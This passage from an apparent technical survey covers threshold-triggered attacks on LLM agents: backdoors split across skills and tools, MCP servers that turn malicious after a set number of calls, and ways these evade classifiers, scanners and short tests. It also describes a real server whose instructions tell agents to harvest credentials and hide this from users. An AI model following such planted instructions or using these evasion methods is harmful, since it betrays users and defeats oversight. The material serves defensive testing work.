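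Their explanation is that a small N forces each output to carry a larger piece of encrypted material, which makes the agent depart from the expected workflow more often, for example by skipping the verifier or rewriting the outputs. With a large N, the fragments are small but the agent has to complete a longer chain. This seems plausible, and it would mean that the probability of 0.9 in the example above depends on N. However, the experiment covers only one model, which does not follow the chain reliably. A model that completes nearly every chain could tolerate more fragments, so a detector should not look specifically for three.

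Clean accuracy stayed the same throughout, so ordinary performance tests give no hint of how many fragments a skill contains.

### The defences tested

Feng and colleagues tested about 500 skills with Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, two small language models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. The classifiers rated 98.2% and 99.4% of the SkillTrojan skills as safe, almost the same as for harmless skills (100% and 99.6%). When the payload was neither encrypted nor split, they rated only 3.4% and 2.8% as safe.

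So the classifiers can recognise a malicious program when it is unencrypted and in one piece. The researchers removed the encryption and the splitting together, so either or both could be defeating the classifiers. Testing an encrypted payload in one piece would have settled the question. The classifiers are also lightweight, so the result gives little evidence of how a scanner that analyses what the code does would perform.

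A second detector searched the scripts' outputs for text in one common encoding. It flagged 78% of outputs under the default encryption but only 21% after the researchers switched to another scheme, while the attack success rate barely changed (54.3% and 54.6%). Attackers can therefore make detectors that look for the form of the fragments less effective by changing that form.

Triggered runs also used slightly more tool calls than clean ones, because collecting and checking the fragments takes extra steps. The counts stayed within the normal range for complicated questions, so a simple limit on calls would not separate triggered runs from clean ones. The experiments included no attempt to interrupt a run, such as preventing the verifier from executing new code, so the success rates are those of an undefended agent.

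### DemonAgent, the forerunner

The idea of dividing a backdoor among tools is older than SkillTrojan. *DemonAgent* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cuts a malicious program into fragments and puts each into the code of a different tool. As the tools run, they write the fragments in disguised form into the agent's memory, which holds the record of the task so far. After the agent finishes, another component retrieves the fragments, checks them and runs the program if they are complete.

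Unlike SkillTrojan, DemonAgent requires the fragments in a fixed order. Harmless tools may run in between, but if the second poisoned tool runs before the first, the component discards everything. With four fragments, DemonAgent's rule would accept only one of the 24 possible orders, while SkillTrojan's would accept all of them.

Zhu and colleagues treat the strict order as an advantage because it makes accidental activation less likely. An agent that has four tools and calls each at most once can make 64 different sequences of one or more calls. If two of the tools are poisoned and either is harmful alone, only 4 of these sequences are harmless. If the attack needs both poisoned tools, 26 are harmless when the tools can run in any order, and 45 when they must run in a specific order. The paper's formula gives 48 instead of 45, apparently because it leaves out the choice of which harmless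 tools are in the sequence. These counts don't give probabilities, since real requests lead an agent through some sequences far more often than others.

If an attack needs the tools to be called in a strict order, the attacker must steer the agent. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who writes the requests, and they modified some of the benchmark questions so that the agent would call the poisoned tools in sequence. SkillTrojan numbers its fragments, so it doesn't need a particular sequence, though its altered instructions still steer the agent somewhat.

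DemonAgent's attack succeeded 100% of the time on all 14 kinds of task and all three models. An auditor based on GPT-4o, which read the agent's memory afterwards, detected it 0% of the time. The same auditor caught every attack when the fragments were neither disguised nor split. But its instructions said that the content had no problems in its execution logic and, twice, that all the tool calls and results were fictitious, which gave it a reason to dismiss anything odd.

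The version with the disguise but no splitting scored the same 100% and 0% everywhere, so the headline figures do not depend on splitting. Splitting did lower the detection rate when the disguise was weak or absent. DemonAgent showed that tools can each carry part of a backdoor and that the parts can come together in one run while the agent completes its task, but not that such an attack is undetectable. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since reported average defence rates against it of 72% to 100%, depending on the model.

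### When the model does the assembling

SkillTrojan has a sharp activation threshold because a program counts the fragments. If one is missing, the verifier stops, and even a capable model can't supply it. The threshold is less sharp when the fragments are plain instructions that the model combines.

*CoRedSkill* (2026) spreads an attack over three skills that an agent uses one after another. On 24 tasks, the attack never succeeded with zero or one skill poisoned, succeeded 36.6% of the time with two, and always succeeded with all three. With two, the agent could sometimes work out the missing step from the remaining malicious instructions. Cleaning one of the three poisoned skills therefore reduces the danger but does not remove it.

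Undoing parts of the attack weakened it more in a similar experiment, reported in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's example, an agent reviews prescriptions using three altered skills. The first plays down drugs that the patient has recently stopped taking, the next lowers the severity of any interaction with them, and the last drops low-priority alerts from the summary, so a serious warning never reaches the doctor. Each change can be justified on its own. The paper defines the attack so that undoing any single change removes the harm, and three annotators checked every test case for this. Even so, the attack still succeeded 13% to 18% of the time when the researchers undid one change out of three, and less than 10% of the time when they undid two.

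Order matters again in some of these attacks. In the prescription example, each step works on the previous step's output, and in such chains undoing the first change weakened the attack most. When the parts contributed independently to the final output, it made little difference which one the researchers removed.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Runaway Reaction* that harm can arise even when nobody has planted anything. They searched public marketplaces for pairs of harmless skills that together accomplish something malicious. In their formal argument, they treat a skill as a list of capabilities and consider every sequence in which an agent could use them. A skill with two capabilities allows 4 sequences, so separate reviews of two such skills cover 8. Together the skills allow 64, the same count as for the four tools above. If the harm lies only among the 56 sequences that neither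 review covers, examining the skills one at a time cannot reveal it. SkillTrojan is easier for a reviewer to catch because its verifier looks wrong even when read alone, while a pair of unmodified skills contains no such part.

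## Tools that turn malicious after a number of calls

A server with a call-count threshold does its advertised job until the number of calls reaches the threshold. It keeps counting across requests, whereas SkillTrojan restarts its count with each request. The attacker needs only a call counter and a rule that compares it with the threshold.

Two successive calls to a tool can have different effects even when the tool's name, description and arguments are identical. The malicious code might misuse the arguments, return instructions for the model, or give a wrong answer. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of an investment tool that normally provides accurate analyses but at some point urges the user to buy a particular stock. They also point out that neither the host nor the model usually has access to a tool's code, so neither can check what the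 next call will do.

### Where the server keeps the count

Most hosts start a local server (one on the user's machine) automatically whenever the user opens the application. If the server keeps its call count in memory, the count returns to zero each time the server restarts. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a workstation in security company Corelight's lab where a coding assistant started one MCP server 162 times in a week. An attack that needed fifty calls within a single run might never activate there.

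A call count that restarts with each session is the easiest kind to test, because the tester can reproduce the attack from the beginning in every new session. However, the tester has to make all the calls within one session, because calls from separate sessions don't add up.

A local server can also save its count to a file, which survives restarts. The threshold then applies to the whole life of the installation, so a user who makes three calls a day reaches a threshold of fifty in the third week. Testers often run unknown software in a disposable environment and delete it after each run. This resets the count, so although the practice is sensible with most malware, a tester here would have to keep the same installation between runs. The tester does have the program, though, and can search it for code that stores a number and acts on it.

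A tester can't see a remote server's code or its call count. The operator can also replace the code at any time, as the provider of a wallpaper tool does in an example from *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions.

A remote operator can also choose whether to count calls separately for each user or keep one total for everybody. Suppose a thousand people each make twenty calls a day and the threshold is a total of 100,000. The attack activates for all of them at the end of the fifth day, so a tester who made 500 calls on the first day could not have seen it. After the fifth day, anyone who tests the server will see the malicious behaviour on the first call. If the server counts each user separately, a tester with a new account always starts at zero, even when the server has been attacking older users for months, so a clean result from that account is little evidence that those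 users are safe.

### Other conditions an attack can wait for

A tool that changes its behaviour after a while may be triggered by time rather than by the number of calls. SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE* describes a real attack that used 19 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, and included planting a malicious MCP server. The first stage stole login tokens quickly, and the second normally followed 48 to 96 hours later, regardless of how many calls were made.

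Another common cause is a new version, which changes the tool for everyone who installs it, however many times they have used the old one. Some servers come with installation settings that fetch the latest version at every launch, as Zhao and colleagues note, so a user who has read the source code and found it safe may be running different code the next day.

Even an unchanged version number doesn't rule this out. On Corelight's workstation, one release of a server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (packages by other developers that a program relies on) over five weeks. During that time, 23 of its 69 packages changed while its configuration stayed the same. Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended installation methods for 23 of them pull dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or build. *MCP-38* lists a malicious dependency as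 one form of rug pull.

If a tool starts behaving differently on its fortieth call, it may be running new code. A tester can rule this out for a local server by freezing the code and everything it depends on. Corelight did this with five servers, and the installed packages stayed the same over the next two weeks and 457 launches. If a frozen server's behavior still changes, the tester can look for the cause in its stored data, the clock, the requests it receives and any outside service it contacts.

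Some attacks activate when the user makes a particular request. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) demonstrates a poisoned tool description that instructs the model to send the whole conversation to the attacker once the user types an everyday phrase the attacker has chosen. The user might type it in the first conversation or never, so activation doesn't depend on how many calls the agent has made.

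Comparing two fresh copies of the same server can help separate these causes. If a tester calls one copy every hour and the other once a day, a call-count threshold makes both change after the same number of calls, whereas a time delay makes both change after the same number of days. The comparison works less well for a remote server that counts all users' calls together, since other people's calls also bring it closer to its threshold. It also fails for what *MCP-38* terms gradual behaviour drift, a series of small changes that add up to a malicious tool, because the tool doesn't turn malicious at any single call.

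### Servers that switch between the fifth and fifteenth call

To test MCPShield, their defence for agents that use MCP, Zhou and colleagues built servers that turn malicious after a number of calls. One example is a weather server that lists tools for forecasts and alerts. At a random point between the fifth and fifteenth call, it starts running malicious weather tools while still showing the same harmless listing. They call this drift, although the change is sudden.

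The test used 16 patterns for replacing harmless tools with malicious ones, and each run lasted up to 15 calls. If every switching point from 5 to 15 is equally likely, a tester who stops after ten calls will see the malicious behaviour in 6 of 11 cases, and one who stops after four will never see it. Under the same assumption, an agent that completes all 15 calls will make an average of six calls to malicious tools.

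All six undefended models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2 and Qwen3 235B) had a defence rate of 0% against these attacks. With MCPShield installed, the average rates ranged from 79% to 98%. In each of the five other groups of attacks tested, at least one undefended model resisted some of the time.

The zero result for every model follows largely from the design, so it is less damning than it seems. An agent calls the forecast tool because the user wants a forecast, and it can't know that the call will run different code this time. Safety training can teach a model to refuse a malicious instruction, but it helps little if the harm happens inside a tool that the model has every reason to call.

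The delay may still have made some difference. The example server's name suggests that it switches to the malicious weather tools from one of the other groups, which covertly handle files and open outside connections. Gemini 3 Flash had a defence rate of 40% against that group, where the tools were malicious from the start, and 0% against the servers that switched. A series of good results may have made the model less suspicious, or a long run may simply have given the attack several chances to succeed. The two groups contained only 10 and 16 servers, and nobody ran the same tools with and without the delay, so the comparison can't establish whether the delay mattered.

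The defence rates of zero are also imprecise because they come from only 16 servers. Even if those servers were a random sample of such attacks, which they are not, a model that stopped none of the 16 could still have a true defence rate of up to about 17%.

### What waiting costs the attacker

Malicious code can stay dormant and still run just as well on the thousandth call as on the first. An attack that relies on a tool's description also needs the model to act on that description once the threshold is reached, when the model's context may contain a lot of other material.

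*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in October 2026 on a 20-round task, where each round consisted of a tool call and its result. The agent had a harmless search tool and a malicious tool that posed as a translator. The malicious tool's description told the agent to use it whenever retrieved text contained a certain corrupted passage. In each run, the researchers inserted this passage into one tool result to trigger the malicious call in the next round, the target round. They did 20 runs for each target round from the second to the twentieth, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent made the malicious call in the target round.

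The attack worked less often the later the passage appeared. It sometimes succeeded against Qwen2.5-72B in early rounds, but its success rate soon dropped to nearly zero. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B failed to follow the description from the start. Success rates fell even faster for cruder attacks, which openly order the model to do something. These often succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B in the first round but rarely afterwards, and they mostly failed against the Qwen2.5 models and OpenAI's o3-mini throughout.

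The proposed explanation is that, as the context grows, the model more often fails to consider the condition in the description when reasoning, and so does not choose the malicious tool. In five further scenarios, the ordinary attack had a success rate of 0% in its worst round. These results add little evidence that the attack weakens in later rounds, because the researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, which had ignored the attack even in early rounds of the first task.

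These results don't directly test a call-count threshold, because the description was in the context from the beginning and the experiments varied the round in which its condition came true. The models with published details are also old by now. A newer model might keep better track of a long context, which would help the attacker, or it might recognise the attack in the first round. A defender can't rely on the decline either, since the paper also reports a variant that remains effective for much longer.

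The decline takes place within a single session, so its effect depends on where the server stores its count. A count kept in memory has to reach its threshold during one session, and a high threshold means a long context. A count stored in a file or on a remote server can reach the same threshold at the start of a new session, when the context is still short, so three weeks of waiting need not weaken the attack.

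An attacker who controls a tool's code doesn't need the model to follow instructions, but the code can access only what its server can reach. A local server may be able to read the user's files directly. A remote server receives only the arguments of each call from the user's machine, so an attacker who wants files has to get the agent to fetch them, which again depends on the model following instructions.

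Every attacker also loses potential victims by waiting, because some users will abandon the tool before it turns malicious. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the remaining users give up after each call. An attack with a threshold of three calls would still reach 94% of the original users, but one with a threshold of five would reach 90%, and one with a threshold of fifty only 36%. An attacker who wants many victims therefore has a reason to keep the threshold low, where a moderately patient tester can find it.

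### Demonstrations and real attacks

The best-known example of a delayed change is a demonstration in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited*, which used a server whose only visible purpose was to supply a random fact of the day. The user approved a harmless tool description at installation, but the second time the server started, it supplied a malicious description that needed no new approval. According to Fogel (2026) in *Deadbugz*, a report for the security company Pillar Security, the demonstration took place in April 2025, and the altered tool made a trusted WhatsApp server send the user's chat history to an attacker.

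*MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a real-world example, but Invariant Labs wrote the malicious server to show the danger. The server also counts launches rather than calls, so a tester could make a thousand calls in the first session without activating it, and then activate it with a single restart.

The counterfeit postmark-mcp package was used in a real attack in 2025. Fogel recounts that it gained users before an update made it secretly copy outgoing e-mails. The malicious behavior came with the new version, regardless of how often anyone had used the package.

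Koi's *MCP Malware Wave Continues* documents another real package, which had hundreds of installs. It ran commands on the user's machine, as advertised, but also opened two hidden connections that let an attacker control the machine. One opened during installation, before the agent had called any tool. Fogel again attributes the malicious behaviour to an update.

A call-count threshold appeared outside research in August 2026. Fogel found that a single GitHub account had submitted 23 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's projects) within 74 minutes on 10 August. Most of the projects involved AI, MCP or software development. Seventeen of the requests added the same remote MCP server to a project's configuration, four pointed to a hidden script on the developer's machine, and two were for directories or listings.

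The server offered two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it, and counted each client's calls separately in memory. After a client's third call, the server changed the tool descriptions and prompt templates it supplied. The new versions contained instructions for the agent to search the user's machine for login keys, cloud credentials and similar secrets, and to hide this from the user. Pillar Security's researchers confirmed the behaviour by sending the server harmless text, and found the same logic in its source code.

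A tester who called each of the two tools once would have stopped one call short of the three-call threshold. Even after a third call, the tester would have had to request the tool list or a prompt template again to see the attack, because the call results remained harmless. Changing the tool list in response to calls breaks a rule that MCP had tightened only weeks before, but the rule did not stop this server. Pinning would flag the altered tool descriptions, but a fingerprint that covers only tools would miss the altered prompt templates.

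In most of the requests the server was remote, so it could not read the secrets itself and depended on the agent to follow its instructions. Fogel does not report whether any agent did, so the campaign's success rate is unknown, and it may have had no victims. When Fogel reviewed the 23 requests, 19 were closed and four were still open, and no project had accepted one through GitHub's merge function. The account had also published the server's source code, where anyone could have found the threshold without calling the tool. The case confirms that someone tried to distribute a tool with a working call-count threshold, but it doesn't show that the tool ever stole anything.

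No attack with a tool-count or fragment threshold appears to have been confirmed outside research, but this is only weak evidence that none has taken place. The August server contained its whole attack in one program, so investigators who found it could understand it. Investigators who found one tool from an attack like ShareLock would have only a single share and might not realise it was part of an attack.

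## Why standard tests miss these attacks

To check whether a tool is safe for an agent, testers usually scan its description by itself for anything that looks like an instruction. They may also run the agent on short tasks, each starting from a clean environment, and count how often an attack succeeds. Finally, they check that the agent still does its ordinary work with the tool installed. These checks make sense for an ordinary poisoned tool, whose instruction is complete as soon as the host loads it.

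Standard tests often don't create the conditions that activate a threshold attack. A tool-count threshold requires enough poisoned tools in the same context, which never happens when descriptions are scanned one at a time. A fragment threshold requires one run to release every fragment, often in response to a request that contains the attacker's trigger, but a tester who tries each script separately gets at most one fragment per run. A call-count threshold requires enough calls to accumulate in one counter, but a short test ends too early, and a clean environment can reset the counter to zero.

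Testing an agent on ordinary tasks doesn't reveal these attacks, because the tools do their advertised jobs until the threshold is reached. In *MCP-SafetyBench*, Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 completed 45.9% of the benchmark's tasks without an attack and 15.9% with one. That drop is easy to notice, partly because almost half of the attacks aimed to make the task fail, whereas a dormant attack would leave the rate at 45.9%.

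Even an active attack can leave ordinary performance intact. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured task completion and attack success in the same runs. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash completed similar shares of the users' tasks (65.2% and 66.0%), but the attacks succeeded 55.6% of the time against Gemini and 11.2% against Qwen.

### How long a test has to be

To test MCPShield, Zhou and colleagues built servers that switch to malicious tools at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth call. If all eleven points are equally likely, a test of m calls reaches the switch with probability (m − 4)/11, for any m from 4 to 15. A 10-call test therefore has about a 55% chance of reaching it.

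Repeating a short test is a poor substitute for running a longer one, although testers normally prefer many short runs when estimating a success rate. If the server draws a new switching point each time it starts, a 10-call test misses the switch with probability 5/11, so three such tests reach it with probability 1 − (5/11)³, or 91%. One 15-call test is certain to reach it and uses half as many calls. If the server always switches at the twelfth call and restarts its count for each test, 10-call tests will never reach the switch, no matter how many are run.

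MCPShield's check before first use missed most of the switching servers. The check makes trial calls with invented arguments and has a language model judge the results. For the switching servers, Zhou and colleagues set it to two trial calls per tool. With Gemini 3 Flash, it caught 14.6% of these servers, compared with 80% to 100% of the attacks in each of the five other groups. With Kimi K2, it caught 2.4%, compared with 60% to 100% in the other groups.

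With GPT-4o mini, the check caught 55% of these attacks, though it is odd that it caught any. False alarms can't account for that, because GPT-4o mini rejected only 2.4% of harmless servers. The paper doesn't explain this, but some servers may offer enough tools for the trial calls to reach an early switching point, or the model may have rejected them because of something in the listing.

The experimenters chose the range of 5 to 15, but an attacker can choose a later call, so a test of any fixed length can miss the attack. Testers can make the attacker's choice harder by varying the length. If they draw it at random between 1 and 100 calls, each test has a 51% chance of reaching a threshold of 50 and an 11% chance of reaching a threshold of 90. A fixed 50-call test uses about the same number of calls as the random tests do on average, but it reaches every threshold up to 50 and none above.

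Long tests still help even if an attacker can set the activation threshold beyond the test's length, because fewer users reach a higher threshold. If 2% of the remaining users leave at each call, as assumed earlier, fewer than 2% of the original users would reach a threshold of 200 calls.

### Fifty tools and 19,600 sets of three

Testers miss these attacks because they test the tools separately. Suppose a company's agents use 50 tools, and an attack needs three poisoned ones. A single session with all 50 tools loaded contains all 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible sets of three, so testers don't need a new session for each set.

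If testers try 50 tools in five batches of ten, each batch contains 120 sets of three, so the batches cover 600 of the 19,600 possible sets, or about 3%. The testers' odds improve if the attacker plants spares. With five poisoned tools, any three of which are enough to activate the attack, a random division into batches puts at least three in the same batch 24% of the time.

Testing all the tools together once isn't enough to catch ShareLock, because its reconstruction trigger arrives later in a server update. Testers have to repeat the joint test whenever any of the tools changes.

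One session with no sign of an attack doesn't rule one out either, because an agent may ignore or refuse an active attack. If the attack succeeds 90% of the time, as Liu and colleagues report for ShareLock, two sessions have a 99% chance of revealing it. At 22.9%, the overall rate for ordinary tool poisoning in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, a tester needs 12 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once.

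### When the tools cannot all be loaded together

A host may limit the number of tools, or two servers may be unable to run side by side. Software engineers have dealt with such restrictions for decades in combinatorial testing. That work has nothing to do with language models, but much of the mathematics applies here.

Combinatorial testing uses covering arrays, which are lists of test configurations in which every combination of t settings appears at least once. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) gives the example of a system with four components, each with three possible settings. Testing every combination takes 3⁴ = 81 configurations, but ten are enough to include every pair of settings.

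For a tool-count threshold, only which tools are present together matters, so the test design can be simpler. If the host accepts 30 of the 50 tools at a time, a tester can divide the tools into five groups of ten and run one session for each of the ten possible choices of three groups. Any three tools belong to at most three groups, so each of the 19,600 possible sets of three tools is present in at least one session.

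Covering all combinations of up to t factors is as good as exhaustive testing if no failure involves more than t, according to *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019). Because some failures may involve more, testers often add random tests, as *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) points out. In the ten-session plan, no session includes tools from four different groups, which leaves out 22% of all sets of four tools. The plan could therefore miss a ShareLock attack with a threshold of three if the update puts the trigger in a tool that carries no share, because the attack then needs four tools together.

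Measurements of accidental faults show how large t must be to find most of them. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) cites a study of real systems in which tests of all pairs would find 70% of faults, tests of all triples 90%, and tests of all sets of six every fault. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) gives about half for pairs and over 99% for sets of six. It would be wrong to apply either set of figures to attacks.

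Programming mistakes aren't designed to escape testing, but an attacker can choose a threshold of seven poisoned tools precisely because testers stop at combinations of six. The attacker is limited by having to get all seven installed.

When a session does go wrong, the tester still has to work out which of the 30 tools caused it. A covering array doesn't identify the combination responsible, but *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* describes an extension, the locating array, that does. Removing one tool at a time and putting it back fails when the attack has spare shares. If all five poisoned tools of a (3, 5) attack are present, the attack still works without any one of them. The tester has to permanently remove each tool whose absence makes no difference. After 30 such steps, three poisoned tools remain. The other two are too few to trigger the attack, so running them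 reveals nothing, but a reviewer can look for them by comparing the removed tools' descriptions with the three already found.

Covering arrays of this kind also don't account for the order in which tools run. They would be little use against DemonAgent, which activates only when four tools run in one specific order out of 24 possible orders.

### Logic bombs and malware that sleeps

Security researchers knew about dormant attacks long before LLM agents existed. A logic bomb, for example, is hidden code that does nothing until some condition holds. In the textbook example, a programmer's code deletes the company's files once the programmer's name disappears from the payroll. Ordinary testing misses it because the name is still on the payroll during the test.

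Malware analysts had a similar problem with time. They run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does, and can usually spare only a few minutes for each file. Malware authors therefore wrote programs that slept for longer than that. Sandbox developers then made the sleep command return at once, and some malware ran pointless calculations to cause the delay instead.

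Testers can reach a call-count threshold quickly, much as they can reach a time threshold by speeding up the clock. A counter usually can't distinguish an agent's calls from a simple script's, so a script can quickly make a thousand calls and hand over to the agent for the last few. This fails if the server also waits for days to pass before activating the attack.

Analysts also search the code for places where it checks a date or a counter, then force the program down both paths instead of waiting for the condition to be met. This should work well on a local server with a call-count threshold, but not on a remote one, whose code the tester can't see. It is also unlikely to help with ShareLock if the model reconstructs the instruction, because then there is no check in the code to force.

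Some malware looks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing harmful if it finds them. A malicious tool can do the same during a test. MCPShield marks its trial calls as mock calls, and one of Zhou and colleagues' own test servers carried out its covert file operations only in calls without that mark. Trial calls should therefore look exactly like real ones.

### What current benchmarks vary

MCP-SafetyBench, an ICLR 2026 poster, is one of the more realistic benchmarks for MCP. It has 245 cases on real servers, and attack success rates ranged from 29.8% to 48.2% across the 13 models tested, none of them newer than 2025. Each case contains exactly one attack, which is in place before the agent starts, and allows the agent up to 20 steps.

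In side experiments on 53 financial tasks with GPT-4.1, Zong and colleagues varied the number of servers and the step limit, which they otherwise held fixed. The attack success rate was 43.4% with two servers, 45.3% with three and 47.2% with four, an increase of one successful attack per added server. Changing the step limit from 10 to 30 made almost no difference, as one would expect when the attack is active from the start. This result provides little evidence about attacks that wait before activating.

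MCP-SafetyBench includes rug pulls, which it illustrates with a tool that changes after several normal calls. Its percentages imply only seven such cases, with an average attack success rate of 44% across the models. The results aren't broken down by when the tool changed, so they can't show how the length of a test affects detection. Zong and colleagues compared their benchmark with five other MCP benchmarks, including MCPTox. Only two of the six cover rug pulls, and only MCP-SafetyBench combines them with multi-step tasks.

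Two other benchmarks do use dormant attacks. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,970 episodes in which a malicious tool behaves plausibly while the agent tries it out. The tool becomes harmful only if the final call has a certain combination of settings and circumstances, such as a risky option switched on and a safety check left out. The defender gets three trial calls, because one or two gave it almost no ability to tell good tools from bad. However, because the trigger is a combination of conditions, more trial calls bring the attack no closer to activating unless one of them happens to match.

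Unlike most benchmarks, Li and colleagues' keeps state between requests. An attacker plants instructions in a tool's result during one request, and the agent carries them into a later one through the conversation, its memory or a reusable skill. The instructions succeeded 8.8% of the time on average when they had to work within a single request, compared with 27.0% when carried through the conversation, 32.4% through memory and 39.2% through skills.

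Short tests can rank models in the wrong order. Within a single request, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17.9% against DeepSeek-R1. When the instructions came back through a skill, the rates rose to 92.6% for Gemini and 57.4% for DeepSeek.

| Test | Attack in each case | Length | State kept between requests | What the attack waits for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPTox | One poisoned tool | One exchange | No | A matching request |
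| Zong and colleagues | One attack of 20 types | Up to 20 steps | No | Usually nothing |
| Yan and colleagues | One malicious tool | Three trial calls and a final call | No | A combination of settings and circumstances |
| Li and colleagues | Planted content | 2 requests, up to 20 in one experiment | Yes | A later request |
| Zhou and colleagues, switching servers | One malicious server | Up to 15 calls | Yes, within a run | The 5th to 15th call |

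None of these tests raises the number of poisoned tools step by step while keeping the attack the same. *CoRedSkill* did this with zero to three poisoned skills, which revealed that the attack went from never working to always working. Only the 16 switching servers have a call-count threshold.

### Tests that could reach each threshold

To reach a tool-count threshold, a tester has to load the same set of tools that real users have and repeat the test after every update. If each of 50 tools changes once a month and each test takes 12 sessions, the tester needs 600 sessions a month. If a session can hold only 30 tools, the tester can split the 50 into five groups of ten and load three groups at a time. Each tool then appears in six of the ten possible combinations, which raises the total to 3,600 sessions. Holding updates back and testing them together once a month reduces this to 12 sessions,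 or 120 with the 30-tool limit, but users then get updates, including security fixes, up to a month late.

To test for a fragment threshold, the tester has to run whole workflows and record what the scripts do, not just whether the answer is right. Even then, the test won't activate an attack like SkillTrojan unless the tester happens to use the trigger. Since the scripts are on the tester's machine, it probably takes less work to examine the whole skill at once and force any hidden conditions to be met. The tester must then review each complete skill, and repeat the review when any file in it changes.

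A test for a call-count threshold has to keep the same installation between runs and make many calls. After each call, a script can compare the result, the tool list and the prompt templates with earlier versions. The server that Fogel found in August changed its descriptions after the third call while its results stayed harmless, so comparing results alone would have missed it. At five seconds a call, a thousand calls take 83 minutes for one tool, and a thousand calls to each of 50 tools take 69 hours, though the tests can run in parallel. Using a language model to judge every call would cost far more than using a script. MCPShield's trial calls used roughly 10 to 100 times as many tokens as normal use of the server (tokens are the units of text a model processes).

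If the agent has a memory, the tester should inspect that too. In Li and colleagues' experiments with planted instructions, 51.8% of runs wrote to memory without the attack succeeding in the same session. Most tests would count those runs as passes. When the researchers tested such cases again in a new session, the share of successful writes that led to an attack on Qwen3.5-Plus rose from 41.0% to 85.6%.

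Remote servers that count each user's calls separately are still the hardest to test, because the count for a new test account starts at zero. A company could test with an account its employees have used for months, but if the attack activates, it may have access to their real data.

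## Checking tools before they are used

A reviewer can inspect a tool's description and code before an agent calls it, and compare them with earlier versions when the tool is updated. Unlike testing, inspection doesn't depend on reaching the activation threshold.

Users mostly have to arrange such checks themselves. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX Security found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 public MCP servers. The frameworks don't provide the checks either. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is supposed to pass on exactly what a server supplies, and Microsoft replied that its AutoGen framework documents MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of MCP's own software kit said that protection against rug pulls comes from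 the host's review of tool calls. That would not help against Zhou and colleagues' switching servers, because calls to their malicious tools look the same as calls to the harmless ones.

The table lists what each kind of check could find.

| Check | Tool-count threshold | Fragment threshold | Call-count threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning each description separately | One share at a time, with no readable instruction | Little, because the fragments are in scripts | Nothing until the threshold |
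| Reading all descriptions together | Several odd passages, and perhaps the instruction itself | Little, for the same reason | Nothing until the threshold |
| Analysing the code | Possibly nothing, if the model reconstructs the instruction | The fragments and the verifier | The counter, if the code is available |
| Comparing definitions with a stored fingerprint | The trigger, if it arrives in a description | Later changes to the skill, if the fingerprint covers its files | A changed description, but not changed behaviour behind it |

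### Scanning one description at a time

The simplest scanners search a tool's description for suspicious patterns. Shaikh and Montaruli built one from three checks they recommend for agent frameworks. It flags a description if it contains wording typical of an instruction, such as a command followed by a tool's name or a web address. It also flags text in Base64 or hexadecimal, two common ways of writing arbitrary data as characters, and any description longer than 500 characters.

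They ran the scanner on their 45 attack scenarios, which contain 95 descriptions, and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten servers. A scenario counted as rejected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions. The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios (44%), and the instruction patterns caught all 20. The encoding check found nothing because the attacks with encoded text used a simple letter substitution, which the check did not detect. The length check flagged two scenarios, both already caught by the instruction patterns.

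Some of the 25 missed scenarios put the instruction somewhere else, such as in a tool's result. Others phrased it as a policy, wrote it in another language or hid it in invisible characters. Some of these misses are more serious than others. Attacks that switched language and posed as a compliance requirement succeeded 66% of the time, while attacks in invisible characters failed in all 209 attempts.

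The scanner also missed conditional attacks, whose instruction applies only in certain circumstances. Of the study's classes, this one is closest to an attack with a threshold. Shaikh and Montaruli do not list payload splitting among the classes that evaded the scanner, so the scanner apparently caught the split instructions they tried. Because it works by matching ordinary command wording, at least one of the pieces must still have contained some. A share made with Shamir's scheme contains no such wording, so this result does not show that the scanner would catch one.

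The scanner flagged 9 of the 125 harmless descriptions, or 7.2%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be from about 4% to 13%. At a rate of 7.2%, an organisation with 50 harmless tools can expect three or four false alarms and has about a 2% chance of getting none.

A reviewer can easily check four descriptions, but false alarms are a bigger problem for a marketplace. Suppose it lists 10,000 descriptions, 100 of them poisoned, and the scanner catches 44% of those. The scanner will correctly flag 44 descriptions and wrongly flag 713, so only about one in 17 flagged descriptions will be malicious.

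Poisoned descriptions may be much rarer than that. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of the official MCP registry, searched the source code of 14,353 servers for openly poisoned descriptions and found none. If the sample is representative, the true proportion is below 0.03%. But the search extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories it covered, and counting only those raises the upper limit to about 0.09%. The search also used only four patterns, which would not match an obfuscated instruction, let alone a share of one.

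### Reading all the descriptions together

A host can examine all its tool descriptions together with little extra computation. In Shaikh and Montaruli's harmless sample, 122 of the 125 descriptions were no longer than 500 characters. Fifty such descriptions total at most 25,000 characters, or a few thousand words, which a language model can read in one pass.

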